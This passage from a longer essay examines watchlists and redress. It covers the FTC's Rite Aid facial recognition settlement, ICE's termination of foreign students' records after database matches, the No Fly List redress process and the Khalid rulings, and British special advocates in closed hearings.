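A regulator can act without waiting for someone with standing to sue. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the U.S. consumer protection agency, brought and settled a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Rite Aid had used face matching in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. The company disputed the agency's allegations about the technology, and because the case settled, no court tested them.

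Rite Aid built its watchlist from pictures that included security camera footage and photos taken on employees' phones. Many of the pictures were of poor quality. When the software matched a visitor to the list, it alerted store staff. According to the FTC complaint, staff then followed people around the store, told them to leave, searched them, called the police or accused them of past crimes in front of friends and family. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl over a false match.

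According to *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, staff recorded thousands of false positives, and Rite Aid had used facial recognition disproportionately in neighborhoods where non-white residents were the largest group. But the company did not work out how often alerts were wrong. It later gave staff a way to report a "bad match" and required them to use it, but did not check whether they did, according to an FTC press release. In its guidance for other businesses, the FTC said that Rite Aid had no reasonable basis to believe that any particular alert was accurate.

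According to the FTC's complaint against Rite Aid, the company's facial recognition software produced more than 900 alerts for a single listed person in one five-day period, in over 130 stores from New York to Los Angeles. Nearly all of those alerts must have been wrong. A rule that flagged matches for the same person in two distant cities within an hour would have caught many of them, without anyone needing to hear from shoppers.

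Rite Aid did not tell customers that it used face matching, and it discouraged employees from mentioning it. Shoppers who learned of a match did so only when they were accused, and an innocent shopper would have had to guess that a computer was involved before asking for a correction. Shoppers whom staff only followed or watched may never have noticed.

The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face matching for five years and, as Inside Privacy reports, required a monitoring program if it later wanted to use such systems for certain purposes. The main duties are these:

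- Notice: put up clear signs, tell people when their face goes into the database, and tell them when staff act against them because of a match.
- Complaints: investigate them and reply in writing.
- Testing: check the accuracy of the system before and during use, and stop using it if the company cannot control the risks.
- Deletion: destroy the old images and any software built from them, have outside companies do the same, and limit how long it keeps new data.

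Telling suspected thieves that they are on a shop's list does little harm. A ban works only if the person knows about it, and the shop wants thieves to see the sign and go elsewhere. A shop that is helping the police build a case may have a reason to wait before telling someone, but this applies to few of the people on such a list.

Companies often can't notify people because they don't know who they are. A company can hand a letter to someone a guard stopped and identified, but it has nobody to write to if all it has is a frame of video. The duty to notify people on enrollment also misses the innocent shopper who resembles a listed thief, because that shopper was never on the list. The more important duty for that shopper is notice when staff act on a match. This takes almost no extra effort because the guard is already speaking to the shopper, who can often settle the matter by showing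 identification.

Complaints are useful because people who complain are more likely to be innocent than people who do not. A real thief has little reason to ask a shop to look at the footage again. Of the four duties, testing is the most helpful to shoppers whom staff watched but never spoke to, because it does not depend on a complaint. Deletion also protects these shoppers, but it can destroy the picture that a falsely accused person would need to show that the match was wrong.

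These duties will probably never be tried at Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in October 2025.

### A police database and 1.3 million students

In March 2025 officials at U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began running the names of foreign students through the National Crime Information Center, a database of police records. The database includes people with convictions, people who were arrested but never charged, and missing people. Andre Watson, a senior ICE official, explained the search to a judge on April 29 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025). Between 10 and 20 federal employees, along with contractors, spent two to three weeks on the search.

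US immigration officials checked just under 1.3 million foreign students' names against police records and got more than 16,000 hits. The number fell to 13,900, and then to about 6,400 after staff checked whether each record belonged to the student. The American Institute of Physics' *Visa and immigration policy* describes this as discarding false matches. If all the dropped hits were false matches, the first search wrongly flagged about 9,600 students, who made up only 0.7% of the students with no record of their own but 60% of the hits.

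The identity check seems to have worked well. After the lawsuits began, ICE rechecked the matches and found 23 false ones, well under 1% of the 6,400. The larger mistake was that officials treated a match in the database as enough to end a student's right to stay. Under the regulations, a student loses that right over a crime only after a conviction for a violent offense that carries a possible sentence of more than a year.

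Akshar Patel had been cited for reckless driving. The citation was dismissed, and he had disclosed it to the government at least twice. On April 1, ICE sent the State Department a list of 735 students that included him. The State Department replied in less than 24 hours, asking ICE how to prioritize revoking the visas that were still valid and to terminate the records of students who had no valid visa. Fifteen minutes later, an ICE manager ordered staff to terminate the records of everyone on the list.

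Watson testified that his staff had reviewed the hits case by case. The individual files make it hard to believe that this happened, or that it had much effect. Mansi Reddy Bushireddy had faced a shoplifting charge, which ICE's own spreadsheet listed in capitals as "DISMISSED", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Bushireddy v. Lyons*. Manoj Mashatti had an old drunk-driving charge, and its outcome was blank in his file when ICE matched him. Officials acted against him anyway, much as Michigan had done with people whose questionnaires went unanswered.

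A visa lets a student enter the country, and status lets them stay and study. ICE records status in the Student and Exchange Visitor Information System (SEVIS), which universities also use. When ICE changed an entry from "active" to "terminated", it wrote that the student had failed to maintain status and that a criminal records check had identified them "and/or" that they had lost their visa. The government's lawyer later conceded that this was probably the wrong menu option. He guessed that staff chose it because it had a comment box.

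ICE had started about six such terminations in 2024. Between January and early May 2025, it started about 5,500.

### How students found out

ICE did not tell the students. Patel's lawyer, who represented about 125 of them, told the judge that none had received advance notice. Their universities had access to SEVIS, and most of the students who found out did so because someone at the university checked it.

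A CNN report carried by ABC 17 News found that universities in most cases discovered the visa revocations by checking the system, and that several had received no reason. Staff at the University of Texas at Austin found two terminations that way, according to Fortune (2025). The University of Nevada, Las Vegas told students on its website that it was checking the list several times a day, including weekends, and would contact anyone affected (UNLV, 2025). This was a good service, but it depended on the university. Boston University's *Reports of Visa Revocations & SEVIS Record Terminations* (2025) explained that the State Department would typically notify the visa holder of a revocation, not the school. A school might therefore know that a student's status had been terminated without knowing about the visa, while the student might know only about the visa.

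A university is a useful intermediary because it knows where the student is, understands the database and can ring the local ICE office. Although Bushireddy had graduated and was in a work placement, her university reached her the day after the termination. But it could pass on only the vague reason in the record, which did not mention shoplifting, so she had to guess which event it referred to.

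Intermediaries can also make the harm worse. The government's lawyer argued that terminating a record was only a "red flag" for schools to follow up, and that Patel had been in the country lawfully throughout. But he admitted that some schools had seen the entry and told students they could not attend class. The schools had good reason to do this, because students whose records were terminated for failing to maintain status had to leave at once or apply for reinstatement, according to the government's website.

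Judge Ana Reyes, who heard Patel's case, suggested that ICE could simply have sent the universities a letter saying that these students had come up in a search and might be worth checking. She also thought that a letter to Patel would have prevented the dispute, because his lawyers would have replied that he was in status. Secrecy was not an obstacle to sending such letters. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks Trump administration from terminating international student visas* (2025) reports that a California judge who later blocked the terminations across the country found "no countervailing safety or security concerns".

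### The reversal and the rulings that followed

By late April there were about 60 lawsuits, and judges had ordered ICE to restore students' records in dozens of them. On April 25 the Justice Department announced that ICE would restore the records, at least for now. A lawyer for some of the students thought the government had simply "got tired of losing", according to Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025).

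Most of these orders protected only the students who had sued, but in May 2025 Judge Jeffrey White in California issued an injunction covering students in the same position nationwide. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Modifying Preliminary Injunctions Following Limited Remand* (2025) sets out the terms as he revised them in November. ICE may not arrest these students unless it has new information unrelated to the original reason. It also needs the court's approval to undo the restoration of their records on grounds outside the regulations. The order covers students who never found out or could not pay a lawyer, whether or not they know about it. Ramirez's case gave no such help to the 6,332 TransUnion customers.

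The government then argued that the remaining cases were moot, with nothing left to decide, because it had restored the records and written a new policy. Almost all the courts disagreed. Reyes ruled for Patel in February 2026, and Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled for Bushireddy in March. In June a South Dakota court ruled for a postdoctoral fellow whose record showed a dismissed drunk-driving charge and a traffic violation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Individual Employment Rights/Due Process (D.S.D.)* (2026). In July, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026), the judge answered "Horsefeathers!" and rejected the government's argument, made again in that case, that ending a student's record did not end their status.

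In these rulings the judges relied on ordinary administrative law, which requires an agency to give a sensible explanation for its actions. They left open whether the students had a constitutional right to notice, because they did not need to decide it. The government had also argued that the students should have sued under the Privacy Act, which lets people sue over inaccurate federal records. That law covers only citizens, permanent residents and nationals of certain countries. India is not one of those countries, so Bushireddy and Mashatti could not have used it.

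Restoring the records did not undo everything. SEVIS keeps a permanent history of each entry, so an official who opens Bushireddy's file will still see a termination. The State Department had revoked more than 3,000 visas and apparently did not reinstate them, and courts generally cannot review those decisions. A student without a visa can stay but must apply for a new one to return from a trip home. Some students had already left. One went back to Saudi Arabia and was looking for another university, his former roommate told Fortune.

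One lawsuit challenges the visa revocations themselves. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Patti Saris, a judge in Boston, mostly rejected the government's attempt to dismiss a case brought by two higher-education associations. She found that the associations had standing and that courts could review the administration's actions. Many of the students had not known that they had lost their status, according to The PIE News. An association can sue without waiting for each of them to find out, which makes it the closest thing in these cases to a permanent guardian. The students have this protection because universities have an interest in keeping them, but people on most watchlists have nobody with a similar interest.

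### A list disputed in 2026

A lawsuit over immigration enforcement raises the question of who ends up on a list at all. In *Suit alleges DHS targeted people observing and protesting immigration agents*, Fischler (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the Department of Homeland Security used technology to identify people who were watching immigration agents, then retaliated against them. They say the retaliation included revoking their TSA PreCheck and Global Entry memberships, which speed up airport security and border checks.

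If the plaintiffs' allegations are true, officials identified the right people for a bad reason, and better matching would make that worse. A person whom the technology confused with a protester would find it harder to object, because they would lose the same benefit without having been at the protest and would have no obvious way to connect the loss to it.

### Who found the errors

| Case | Who first let the affected person know | Who forced a correction | Who was left out |
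| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TransUnion | A car dealer who had seen the credit report | One customer, suing for 8,185 people | 6,332 people whose alerts no business had received |
| Rite Aid | Store staff, by accusing them | A federal regulator | Shoppers whom staff watched in silence |
| Student records | University staff checking the database | Students with lawyers, then a nationwide order | Students who had left, or who had lost their visas |

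In each case, the people who found out they had been matched heard it from somebody who had seen the match. TransUnion, Rite Aid's head office and ICE had not set out to tell them. Whether they found out depended largely on luck. If the dealer had made up an excuse for refusing the sale, Ramirez would have had no idea that anything was wrong.

Credit law makes people less dependent on luck to learn that they have been wrongly matched. A lender that turns somebody down because of a credit report has to say so and name the company that supplied it. The notice therefore comes from whoever acts on the match, who is most likely to meet the affected person or know their address. The same duty could apply to a university that suspends a student because of a federal database, or to a shop that bans a customer because of a camera match. It would cost little and would reach people whom the list's owner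 cannot find. It would miss people who are only watched more closely because of a match, since nobody turns them down.

The remaining check for those people is to review a random sample of the alerts, as Michigan could have done with the claimants who did not answer.

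## The No Fly List and its redress process

The U.S. government has a list of more than a million people it suspects of terrorism or connects with a suspect, and it rarely tells anyone whether they are on it. It makes an exception for Americans on one part of the list, the No Fly List, if they ask after an airline has refused to let them board. Since 2015 they have also been able to ask for the reasons, reply to them and challenge the result in court. This is a form of redress, a procedure for correcting a decision after it has taken effect. Fewer than one in a hundred people on the larger list could use the full procedure.

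### Who goes on the list

The government built the terrorist watchlist after the attacks of September 11, 2001, by pooling what its agencies knew about suspects. The Threat Screening Center, which the FBI runs with several other departments, manages the list and has the final say on who goes on it. By 2024 it held over a million names, appeals judge Henderson wrote in *Khalid v. Blanche* (2026). About 6,000 of these people were Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*, citing the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog.

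American agencies and foreign allies can nominate someone for the terrorist watchlist. The nominating agency reviews the case first, then the National Counterterrorism Center or the FBI, and finally the Threat Screening Center. The file has to identify the person well enough for an analyst to recognize them later. It also has to support a reasonable suspicion, based on specific information, that they have taken part in terrorism, are taking part in it or intend to, which includes preparing or helping an attack. American police need more than that to make an arrest. They need roughly the same level of suspicion to stop someone on the street, but a stop usually lasts minutes, while a person can stay on the watchlist for years.

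The Center sorts the names into subsets with different effects. The table describes them, based on *Terrorist Watchlist*, an August 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

| Subset | Who is in it | Possible effects on Americans and permanent residents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Fly List | People who meet the reasonable suspicion standard and one of four further criteria | They cannot board any flight to, from or over the United States |
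| Selectee List | People who meet the standard and further criteria that the government keeps secret | Extra screening at airports, sometimes an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the standard | The same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | Everyone else who meets the standard | Officials may refuse permanent residents citizenship or entry |
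| Exceptions | People who do not meet the standard but have a connection to someone who does | Loss of travel benefits such as TSA PreCheck, and extra immigration checks for permanent residents |

To put someone on the No Fly List, the Center must find that they pose a threat of at least one of these:

- terrorism against an aircraft, an airline, its passengers or aviation security;
- domestic terrorism against the American homeland;
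- international terrorism against a U.S. government facility abroad, such as an embassy, a base, a ship or a military aircraft, or the people who work there;
- any violent act of terrorism that the person is "operationally capable" of carrying out.

Only the first criterion is specifically about air travel. All four are predictions, which are harder to refute than claims about the past. Walter Barry could show that he was not the fugitive in Michigan's database, but someone officials consider a threat has no equivalent document to produce.

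### Matching a traveler to a name

Computers do much of the matching against the watchlist, but an analyst at the Threat Screening Center decides whether a possible match is real. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026) describes how this works during a traffic stop. The officer or a dispatcher runs the driver's details through the National Crime Information Center, the police database in which ICE searched for foreign students. If the details resemble a watchlist entry, the officer gets an alert with instructions to phone the Threat Screening Center and not to tell the driver. The analyst who answers may ask for more information, such as a description of the car, and may search other databases.

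The phone call matters because 41% of the encounters officials refer to the Center turn out not to be a match. But in 12 of the 26 interviews GAO held with police and other law enforcement bodies in four states, officials said officers did not report these encounters consistently. GAO chose states with many encounters, so this share may differ elsewhere. If the unreported encounters are like the reported ones, about two in five involve the wrong person, and nobody has told the officer.

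GAO describes people reviewing the file at each step of a nomination, but an agency may have used software earlier to search or sort the intelligence in the file. A reviewer who sees only the result would have trouble noticing what the software had missed. GAO left some details of the matching out of its public reports because agencies considered them sensitive, including examples of the automated alerts and the identifying details that each subset requires.

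### What happens to a request for redress

Travelers who have had trouble at an airport or border can apply to the Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which handles airport security. TSA passes each request to the Threat Screening Center, which finds no connection with anyone on the list for around 98% of applicants. Many of them had only been picked for a random search. Travelers whom officials confused with a listed person can get a number to enter when booking flights, which should prevent the same mistake.

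If the applicant is on the list, the Center and the agency that nominated them check whether they still belong there. Most listed people never learn the result. They get a letter that neither confirms nor denies that they were on the list, though it may say that officials have made any necessary changes to their records. American citizens and permanent residents on the No Fly List get a clearer answer if an airline has turned them away, and only they can take the process further.

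| Stage | What the person learns | Who reviews the case | Who can remove the name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One: the application | Whether they are on the No Fly List, if they qualify for an answer | The Center, with the nominating agency | The Center |
| Two: a request for reasons | Which criterion they meet and, where possible, an unclassified summary, a short account of the secret evidence | The Center, which reads their reply | The Center |
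| Three: the final order | The decision and as much of the reasoning as officials will release | The TSA Administrator, with the Center's recommendation | The Administrator or the Center |
| Appeal to a federal court | The ruling and a redacted record | Judges, who can read the secret parts | The court can set aside the Administrator's order |

The Center therefore decides on the listing, rechecks it, reads the person's reply and advises the Administrator. The Administrator is the first person outside the Center and the nominating agency to judge the evidence. The Administrator can keep the person on the list, take them off or send the case back with questions.

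Other routes mostly send people back to the same program or give them no clear answer. GAO found that members of Congress and customer service centers generally refer people to it. Officials may answer a records request by neither confirming nor denying that any records exist.

### Thirteen travelers and the 2015 reform

Until 2015, even people on the No Fly List got only a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were listed. Thirteen American citizens and permanent residents had sued over this in Oregon. One was Ayman Latif, a disabled Marine veteran who had been unable to fly home from Egypt.

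In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), Judge Anna Brown ruled that the redress process violated due process. She weighed the three factors from *Mathews* and thought the risk of error was high, because the standard of suspicion was low and the government's file was one-sided, since travelers who did not know the allegations could not correct them. She accepted that national security was a very strong interest, but thought the government could protect it while giving people unclassified summaries or showing the evidence to lawyers with security clearances.

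The government chose to provide summaries. That October, more than four years after the lawsuit began, it told seven of the 13 plaintiffs that they were not on the list.

Some of the other plaintiffs continued the case because they thought the new process was still unfair. They wanted all the reasons and evidence, a live hearing with witnesses and a higher standard of proof. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them. The judges read the secret material and held that the government had good security reasons for not disclosing more. They also rejected the claim that the No Fly criteria were too vague for these plaintiffs to know what conduct might put them on the list.

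The reform did not help people who were on the wider watchlist but not on the No Fly List. Anas Elhady, an American citizen, alleged that border officers held him for hours in a freezing cell on his way home from Canada, until he needed to go to a hospital. In September 2019, Judge Anthony Trenga in Virginia ruled in *Elhady v. Kable* that the redress process was inadequate for Elhady and other citizens on the wider list.

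The Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling in 2021, reasoning that delays and searches at airports and borders, which many other travelers also face, did not deprive anyone of liberty in the constitutional sense. It also rejected the plaintiffs' claim of harm to their reputations because the government had not publicly disclosed that they were on the list. Thousands of consumers in the TransUnion case lost for a similar reason. In both cases, the accusation was harder to challenge because it had been kept quiet.

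In *Busic v. Transportation Security Administration* (2023), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, found the reformed No Fly process adequate, partly because people have no fundamental right to travel by plane and no alternative to the list would be completely effective. Julienne Busic had a public conviction for her part in the 1976 hijacking of an American airliner, so she presumably had little trouble guessing why she was on the list. Her case was therefore a poor test of whether a short summary lets someone answer an accusation they do not recognize.

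### Removing people who sue

Yonas Fikre, another American citizen, said FBI agents had questioned him in Sudan about the mosque he attended in Portland, Oregon. By his account, they told him he was on the No Fly List and offered to get him off it if he became an informant. He refused and later sued. The government took him off the list in 2016 and argued that this left the court with nothing to decide. An official promised not to put him back on the list based on the information then available.

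In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let Fikre's lawsuit continue. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the government had not shown that it would keep Fikre off the No Fly List if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque. Without the government's reasons, nobody outside the government could tell whether he had been listed for doing those things.

That ruling makes it harder, but not impossible, for the government to end a lawsuit by delisting the person who brought it. In *Moharam v. Transportation Security Administration* (2025), the D.C. Circuit held that the Center had ended a man's petition against a TSA order by removing him from the list, because the Center's new decision replaced the order.

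Suing can also get someone a quicker review. According to GAO, when the Center learns that a redress applicant has filed a lawsuit, it gives the relevant agencies ten days to send any new information that might affect the listing. GAO found no overall deadline for ordinary requests.

### What Saad bin Khalid could answer

On April 14, 2026, the D.C. Circuit decided two cases about Saad bin Khalid, an American citizen who lived in both Pakistan and the United States as a child. In 2012, when he was 16 or 17, officials gave him extra screening on a trip from Pakistan, and FBI agents questioned him about his activities and contacts there. In 2019 an airline refused to let him board a flight to the United States, and he applied for redress.

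Khalid received his unclassified summary in January 2022. FindLaw's *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration* quotes the government's two concerns. One was his "association with a known terrorist organization", which the quoted passages do not name. The other was his "candor" in the 2012 interview about his contacts and activities in Pakistan from 2008, when he was about 12, to 2012.

Khalid's lawyer replied that his client had been a minor in 2012 and had told the truth as well as he could remember. Khalid denied any association with foreign terrorists, any wish to harm the United States and any ability to carry out an attack. He probably could not have said much else without knowing which organization the government meant or which of his answers it disbelieved. In June 2022 the TSA Administrator kept him on the list.

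In court, Khalid guessed that the case against him was based on statements by his estranged mother, which he called unreliable. If he was right, he knew things about their relationship that no official was likely to know. The judges could check his guess against the secret file, but they could not tell him whether he was right.

The judges had read the file ex parte, seeing the government's evidence without Khalid or his lawyer. American courts permit this only in rare cases, where the government has a valid legal ground for secrecy and strong security reasons, and has already released as much as it can. Officials had filed detailed explanations for most of the withheld material but none for the classified part, and the judges decided for themselves that the classification was proper.

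The judges upheld the order. They followed *Busic* on due process and wrote that Khalid could still travel by other means. For a man living in Pakistan, that could mean flying to a neighboring country and driving across the border. They also dismissed his claim that the listing kept him from making the pilgrimage to Mecca, because he had no concrete plans to travel there through American airspace.

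Courts defer heavily to the government on national security, and the judges asked only whether substantial evidence supported the Administrator's order. They deferred to him even though his findings had "closely tracked" the Center's recommendation, because they thought he could reasonably rely on the Center's expertise.

The judges read the secret file, which still gave Khalid some protection. They would probably have noticed if the file was empty or contradicted the order, and they confirmed that TSA had relied on permissible factors in his case. But they had no way to spot a false statement that fit the rest of the file, though Khalid might have if he had known what it said.

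A more specific summary can help a person contest their listing. The judges mentioned Jamal Tarhuni, whom the government had told of concerns about his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. Knowing the place and period, he replied with a detailed account of what he had done there, and the government took him off the list, citing information that included his reply. One case can't show how often this happens, and some evidence may be too sensitive to describe in even that much detail.

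### Two courts for one name

Khalid also challenged his place on the wider watchlist. Under federal law, appeals against TSA orders go straight to an appeals court, but that court has no power over the Threat Screening Center, so a challenge to the Center's watchlist decision has to start in a district court. Khalid therefore had two cases in two courts about largely the same suspicion.

In *Khalid v. Blanche*, Henderson and one other judge held that the district court could not hear the watchlist case while the TSA order stood. They accepted that being on the watchlist harmed Khalid, through searches at land borders and delays to his wife's visa. But everyone on the No Fly List must also be on the watchlist, so a district judge who took him off the watchlist would also take him off the No Fly List. That would cancel the TSA order, which only the appeals court may do. Khalid therefore lacked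 standing, because the district court could not grant what he wanted. He would first have to get off the No Fly List and then return to the district court.

Judge Pillard dissented. She thought that a district court order would bind the Center, not TSA, and that ending a TSA order as a side effect was different from setting it aside. The Center ends TSA orders in this way when it removes someone. She compared this to a merger, where the appeals court alone reviews certain orders of the communications regulator, but a district court can still decide that the merger itself breaks antitrust law. Courts also presume that people can challenge what agencies do, and the government had not argued that Khalid must win his No Fly case first.

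The judges also disagreed about what the TSA Administrator decides. Henderson reasoned that the Administrator must find that a person meets the watchlist standard, because the No Fly standard includes it. Pillard answered that TSA takes the person's place on the watchlist as given and sees only the redress file, while the Center may hold much more information. Her reading of the procedure seems more natural, since the watchlist question goes to the Center, which gives TSA its answer. If she is right, no court has yet reviewed the evidence for putting Khalid on the watchlist.

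Pillard thought the majority had put the court in tension with the Sixth and Ninth Circuits, which had allowed such cases to start in district courts. Henderson distinguished both cases. The Sixth Circuit's dated from before the 2015 reform, when TSA did not issue final orders, and the Ninth Circuit's was brought by Fikre, who was already off the list.

Both opinions accept a strange practical result. The Center reviews its entries on Americans twice a year, and each new decision replaces the TSA order. Khalid can therefore start a new lawsuit in the district court against his current listings, provided he does not use the redress program again. If he does, and TSA issues another order against him, he is back where he was in 2022. Someone in his position may now do better in court by avoiding the redress program the government created for them.

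### How many people get off the list

Americans and permanent residents sent the redress program about 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023, and GAO found that 289 had to do with the terrorist watchlist. The outcomes were:

- 171 people stayed on the list with no change;
- 88 came off it;
- 21 had never been on it, and officials had confused them with someone who was;
- 9 moved to a subset with milder effects.

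Leaving out the 21 cases of mistaken identity, about a third of the applicants who really were on the list came off it.

Nearly all the 88 removals from the No Fly List must have happened at stage one, where the Center and the nominating agencies reread their own files, so these people came off the list without seeing any reasons. Only nine people asked for reasons at stage two during GAO's period. One of them moved off the No Fly List to a lower subset, and the other eight were still waiting when the period ended. One person reached stage three and stayed on the list. As of April 2024, nobody had ever come off the list at that stage.

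The 289 cases also cover the whole watchlist, and most of its subsets have no second stage. A person officers search at every airport may have won at stage one and received only the letter that neither confirms nor denies anything.

The wait for reasons can be long. Khalid received his summary more than two years after the airline turned him away, although the final decision followed within five months. GAO recommended overall time limits for redress and better tracking of how long several agencies take to respond. The agencies that commented accepted its recommendations, but 23 of the review's 24 recommendations were still open in August 2025.

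### People who never complained

The figures are not enough to estimate how many of the 6,000 Americans on the list should not be there. Applying the one-third removal rate to all of them would give about 2,000, but the figures do not show that the rate holds for everyone on the list.

The 88 removals are compatible with an error rate of 10% or 50%, depending on who complains. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 268 applicants who were on the list came from a fixed group of 6,000, and that the Center made the right decision about each of them. If 600 people in the group (10%) did not belong on the list, about 15% of them complained, compared with 3% of those who did belong. That is plausible, since innocent people have more reason to complain. If 3,000 (50%) did not belong, about 3% of them complained, compared with 6% of the others. This is also possible, if many unjustified entries are old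 ones about people who seldom travel and have noticed nothing.

A removal also doesn't show that the original listing was a mistake. According to GAO, the Center may remove someone because the information against them was wrong, because somebody added an innocent traveler's details to a suspect's record, or because circumstances have changed, for example after the person cut ties with a suspect. A decision to keep someone on the list is weak evidence that the listing was correct, since at stage one the applicant does not know the allegation and cannot rebut it.

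The removals do show that 88 listings failed a further review by the agencies that had made or approved them. The Center was already supposed to review every entry on an American twice a year. The facts may have changed since the last review for some of the 88, but for the others the regular review either missed something or had not happened on time. GAO recommended that the Center start tracking whether it kept to its schedule.

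Independent reviewers with access to the secret files could estimate the share of unjustified entries by examining a random 300 of the 6,000 American entries and reporting how many they would remove. The estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. The reviewers would still be relying on the government's information, so agents could recheck the main allegation in a subsample of cases, using travel records or new interviews. This would cost more and might alert some people, but it would show how far the files can be trusted.

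### Whether to tell travelers who are searched on every trip

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) published its review of the terrorist watchlist in January 2025. Congress and the intelligence agencies credit the list with helping to catch terrorists, but people struggle to contest a listing without access to the classified evidence, according to PCLOB's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Terrorist Watchlist Report* (2025). Board members disagreed about whether the government should tell Americans their watchlist status if officers repeatedly search them. Beth Williams, who dissented from disclosure, was the board's only remaining member by April 2026, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

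A suspect who knows for certain that they are on a watchlist may change phones, avoid associates or destroy evidence. Disclosure could also expose an informant or a method of surveillance. GAO reports these as the government's reasons for its general policy of neither confirming nor denying that someone is listed. If the government answered anyone who asked, a terrorist group could also have its members apply and then use those who are not on the list. This matters less for the No Fly List, because an airline has already turned the person away.

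The case for telling travelers whether they are on the list is that repeated searches largely reveal it. Suppose that one traveler in 50,000 is on the list and that officers search those travelers on every flight, while they search everyone else at random on one flight in 20. Someone searched on five flights in a row is then about 64 times as likely to be on the list as to have been picked at random each time. The traveler might instead resemble someone on the list, but the redress program is supposed to fix that. If the searches continue after the traveler has used the number the program provides, the most likely explanation is that they are on the list.

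A terrorist group can make the same inference by sending its members on a few flights. Secrecy therefore does little to stop a careful suspect who flies often, but it keeps innocent frequent travelers from getting a straight answer. Secrecy is still useful when someone has flown only once or twice since being listed, which is a good reason to wait for several searches before telling anyone.

The reasons for a listing are more sensitive than whether someone is listed, because they may point to a source. Yet TSA already discloses some of them. When it denies a transport worker a security credential, it may send the worker a summary of the information against them while refusing to say whether they are on the watchlist. A worker denied a credential may therefore learn more about the accusation than a traveler whom officers search on every trip.

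Telling travelers that they are on the Selectee List would help more if the government also gave them a summary of its reasons and a chance to reply, as it does for the No Fly List. Without the summary, they would still have to guess why they were listed, and under *Elhady*, courts in the Fourth Circuit would be unlikely to order the government to tell them.

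## Secret evidence and the special advocate

A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who can argue for someone barred from seeing the evidence. Saad bin Khalid had none, so the judges who read his secret file heard no argument against it. Britain and Canada appoint special advocates in many such cases. The United States has a weaker version of the role in a deportation court that heard its first case in July 2026.

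Most people in these cases know that the government has accused them, and they can attend part of the hearing, so they are better off than most people on a watchlist. But they may have to answer an accusation without knowing the evidence for it.

### A British closed hearing

Until 1997, a foreigner whom Britain wanted to deport on security grounds could put their case only to three advisers, whose advice the Home Secretary could ignore. The European Court of Human Rights found this inadequate in *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996) and noted that Canada had used security-cleared lawyers in similar cases. Parliament then set up the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which can hear secret evidence, and created special advocates to appear before it. Parliament later allowed closed hearings about restrictions on terrorism suspects and, in the Justice and Security Act 2013, in ordinary civil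 lawsuits.

The Attorney General, who is a member of the government, appoints the advocate from a panel of cleared barristers. The person can usually choose among those available and keeps their own lawyers for the open part of the case. The advocate acts in the person's interests but by law is not responsible to them.

At first the advocate sees only the open material and can talk freely with the person and the open lawyers, but none of them knows the secret case. A careful advocate therefore asks broadly about travel, friends, money and anyone who might hold a grudge.

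Once the government hands over the closed material, the advocate may no longer discuss the case with the person without the court's permission, and the court must let the government object before granting it. The person's open lawyers can still send written messages, but the advocate can do little more than acknowledge them. Advocates seldom ask for permission, partly because the request would show the government what they are thinking. Even a simple question, such as whether the person was in Leeds on a certain day, could reveal what is in the file.

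The advocate and the government then argue over disclosure in the person's absence. The advocate may say that some of the material is already public, or that a summary would do no harm. The court cannot order a disclosure that would damage national security. But if the government refuses to release something the court thinks the person should have, the court can stop the government from relying on it or make the government concede the point.

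At the main hearing, the person attends the open sessions, and the advocate questions officials in the closed ones. The court then writes an open judgment and a closed one, which only the government and the special advocate can read, so people can lose their case for reasons they are not allowed to see. Secrecy may also prove pointless. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held its first closed hearing, at the government's request, and then said that nothing in the closed judgment under review had affected its reasoning.

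### How much the person must be told

*A v United Kingdom* (2009) concerned foreign nationals whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. The European Court of Human Rights thought a special advocate could make up for some of the secrecy, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions. A hearing was unfair if the open case consisted of general assertions and the decision rested "solely or to a decisive degree" on closed material.

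Four of the detainees won on this point. The government accused two of them of raising money for terrorists. It disclosed evidence that they had raised or moved money but kept secret the evidence linking the money to terrorism, so they could explain the money but had no way to challenge the supposed link.

A few months later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*. AF was under a control order, which could confine a suspect to their home for much of the day. Lord Phillips held that suspects need not be told the details or sources of the evidence, but must be told enough about the allegations to give effective instructions. Otherwise the hearing is unfair, however strong the secret evidence is.

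The government's best argument was that disclosure is pointless when the secret evidence is overwhelming and no answer could change the result. Phillips replied that a judge can seldom be sure of that before hearing the answer. He also thought the suspect's family and friends would resent restrictions that nobody had explained to them. Lord Hoffmann accepted the result because Britain was bound by the European ruling, but he thought the ruling was wrong and might destroy the control order system. The Home Secretary revoked some orders, including AF's, rather than disclose more.

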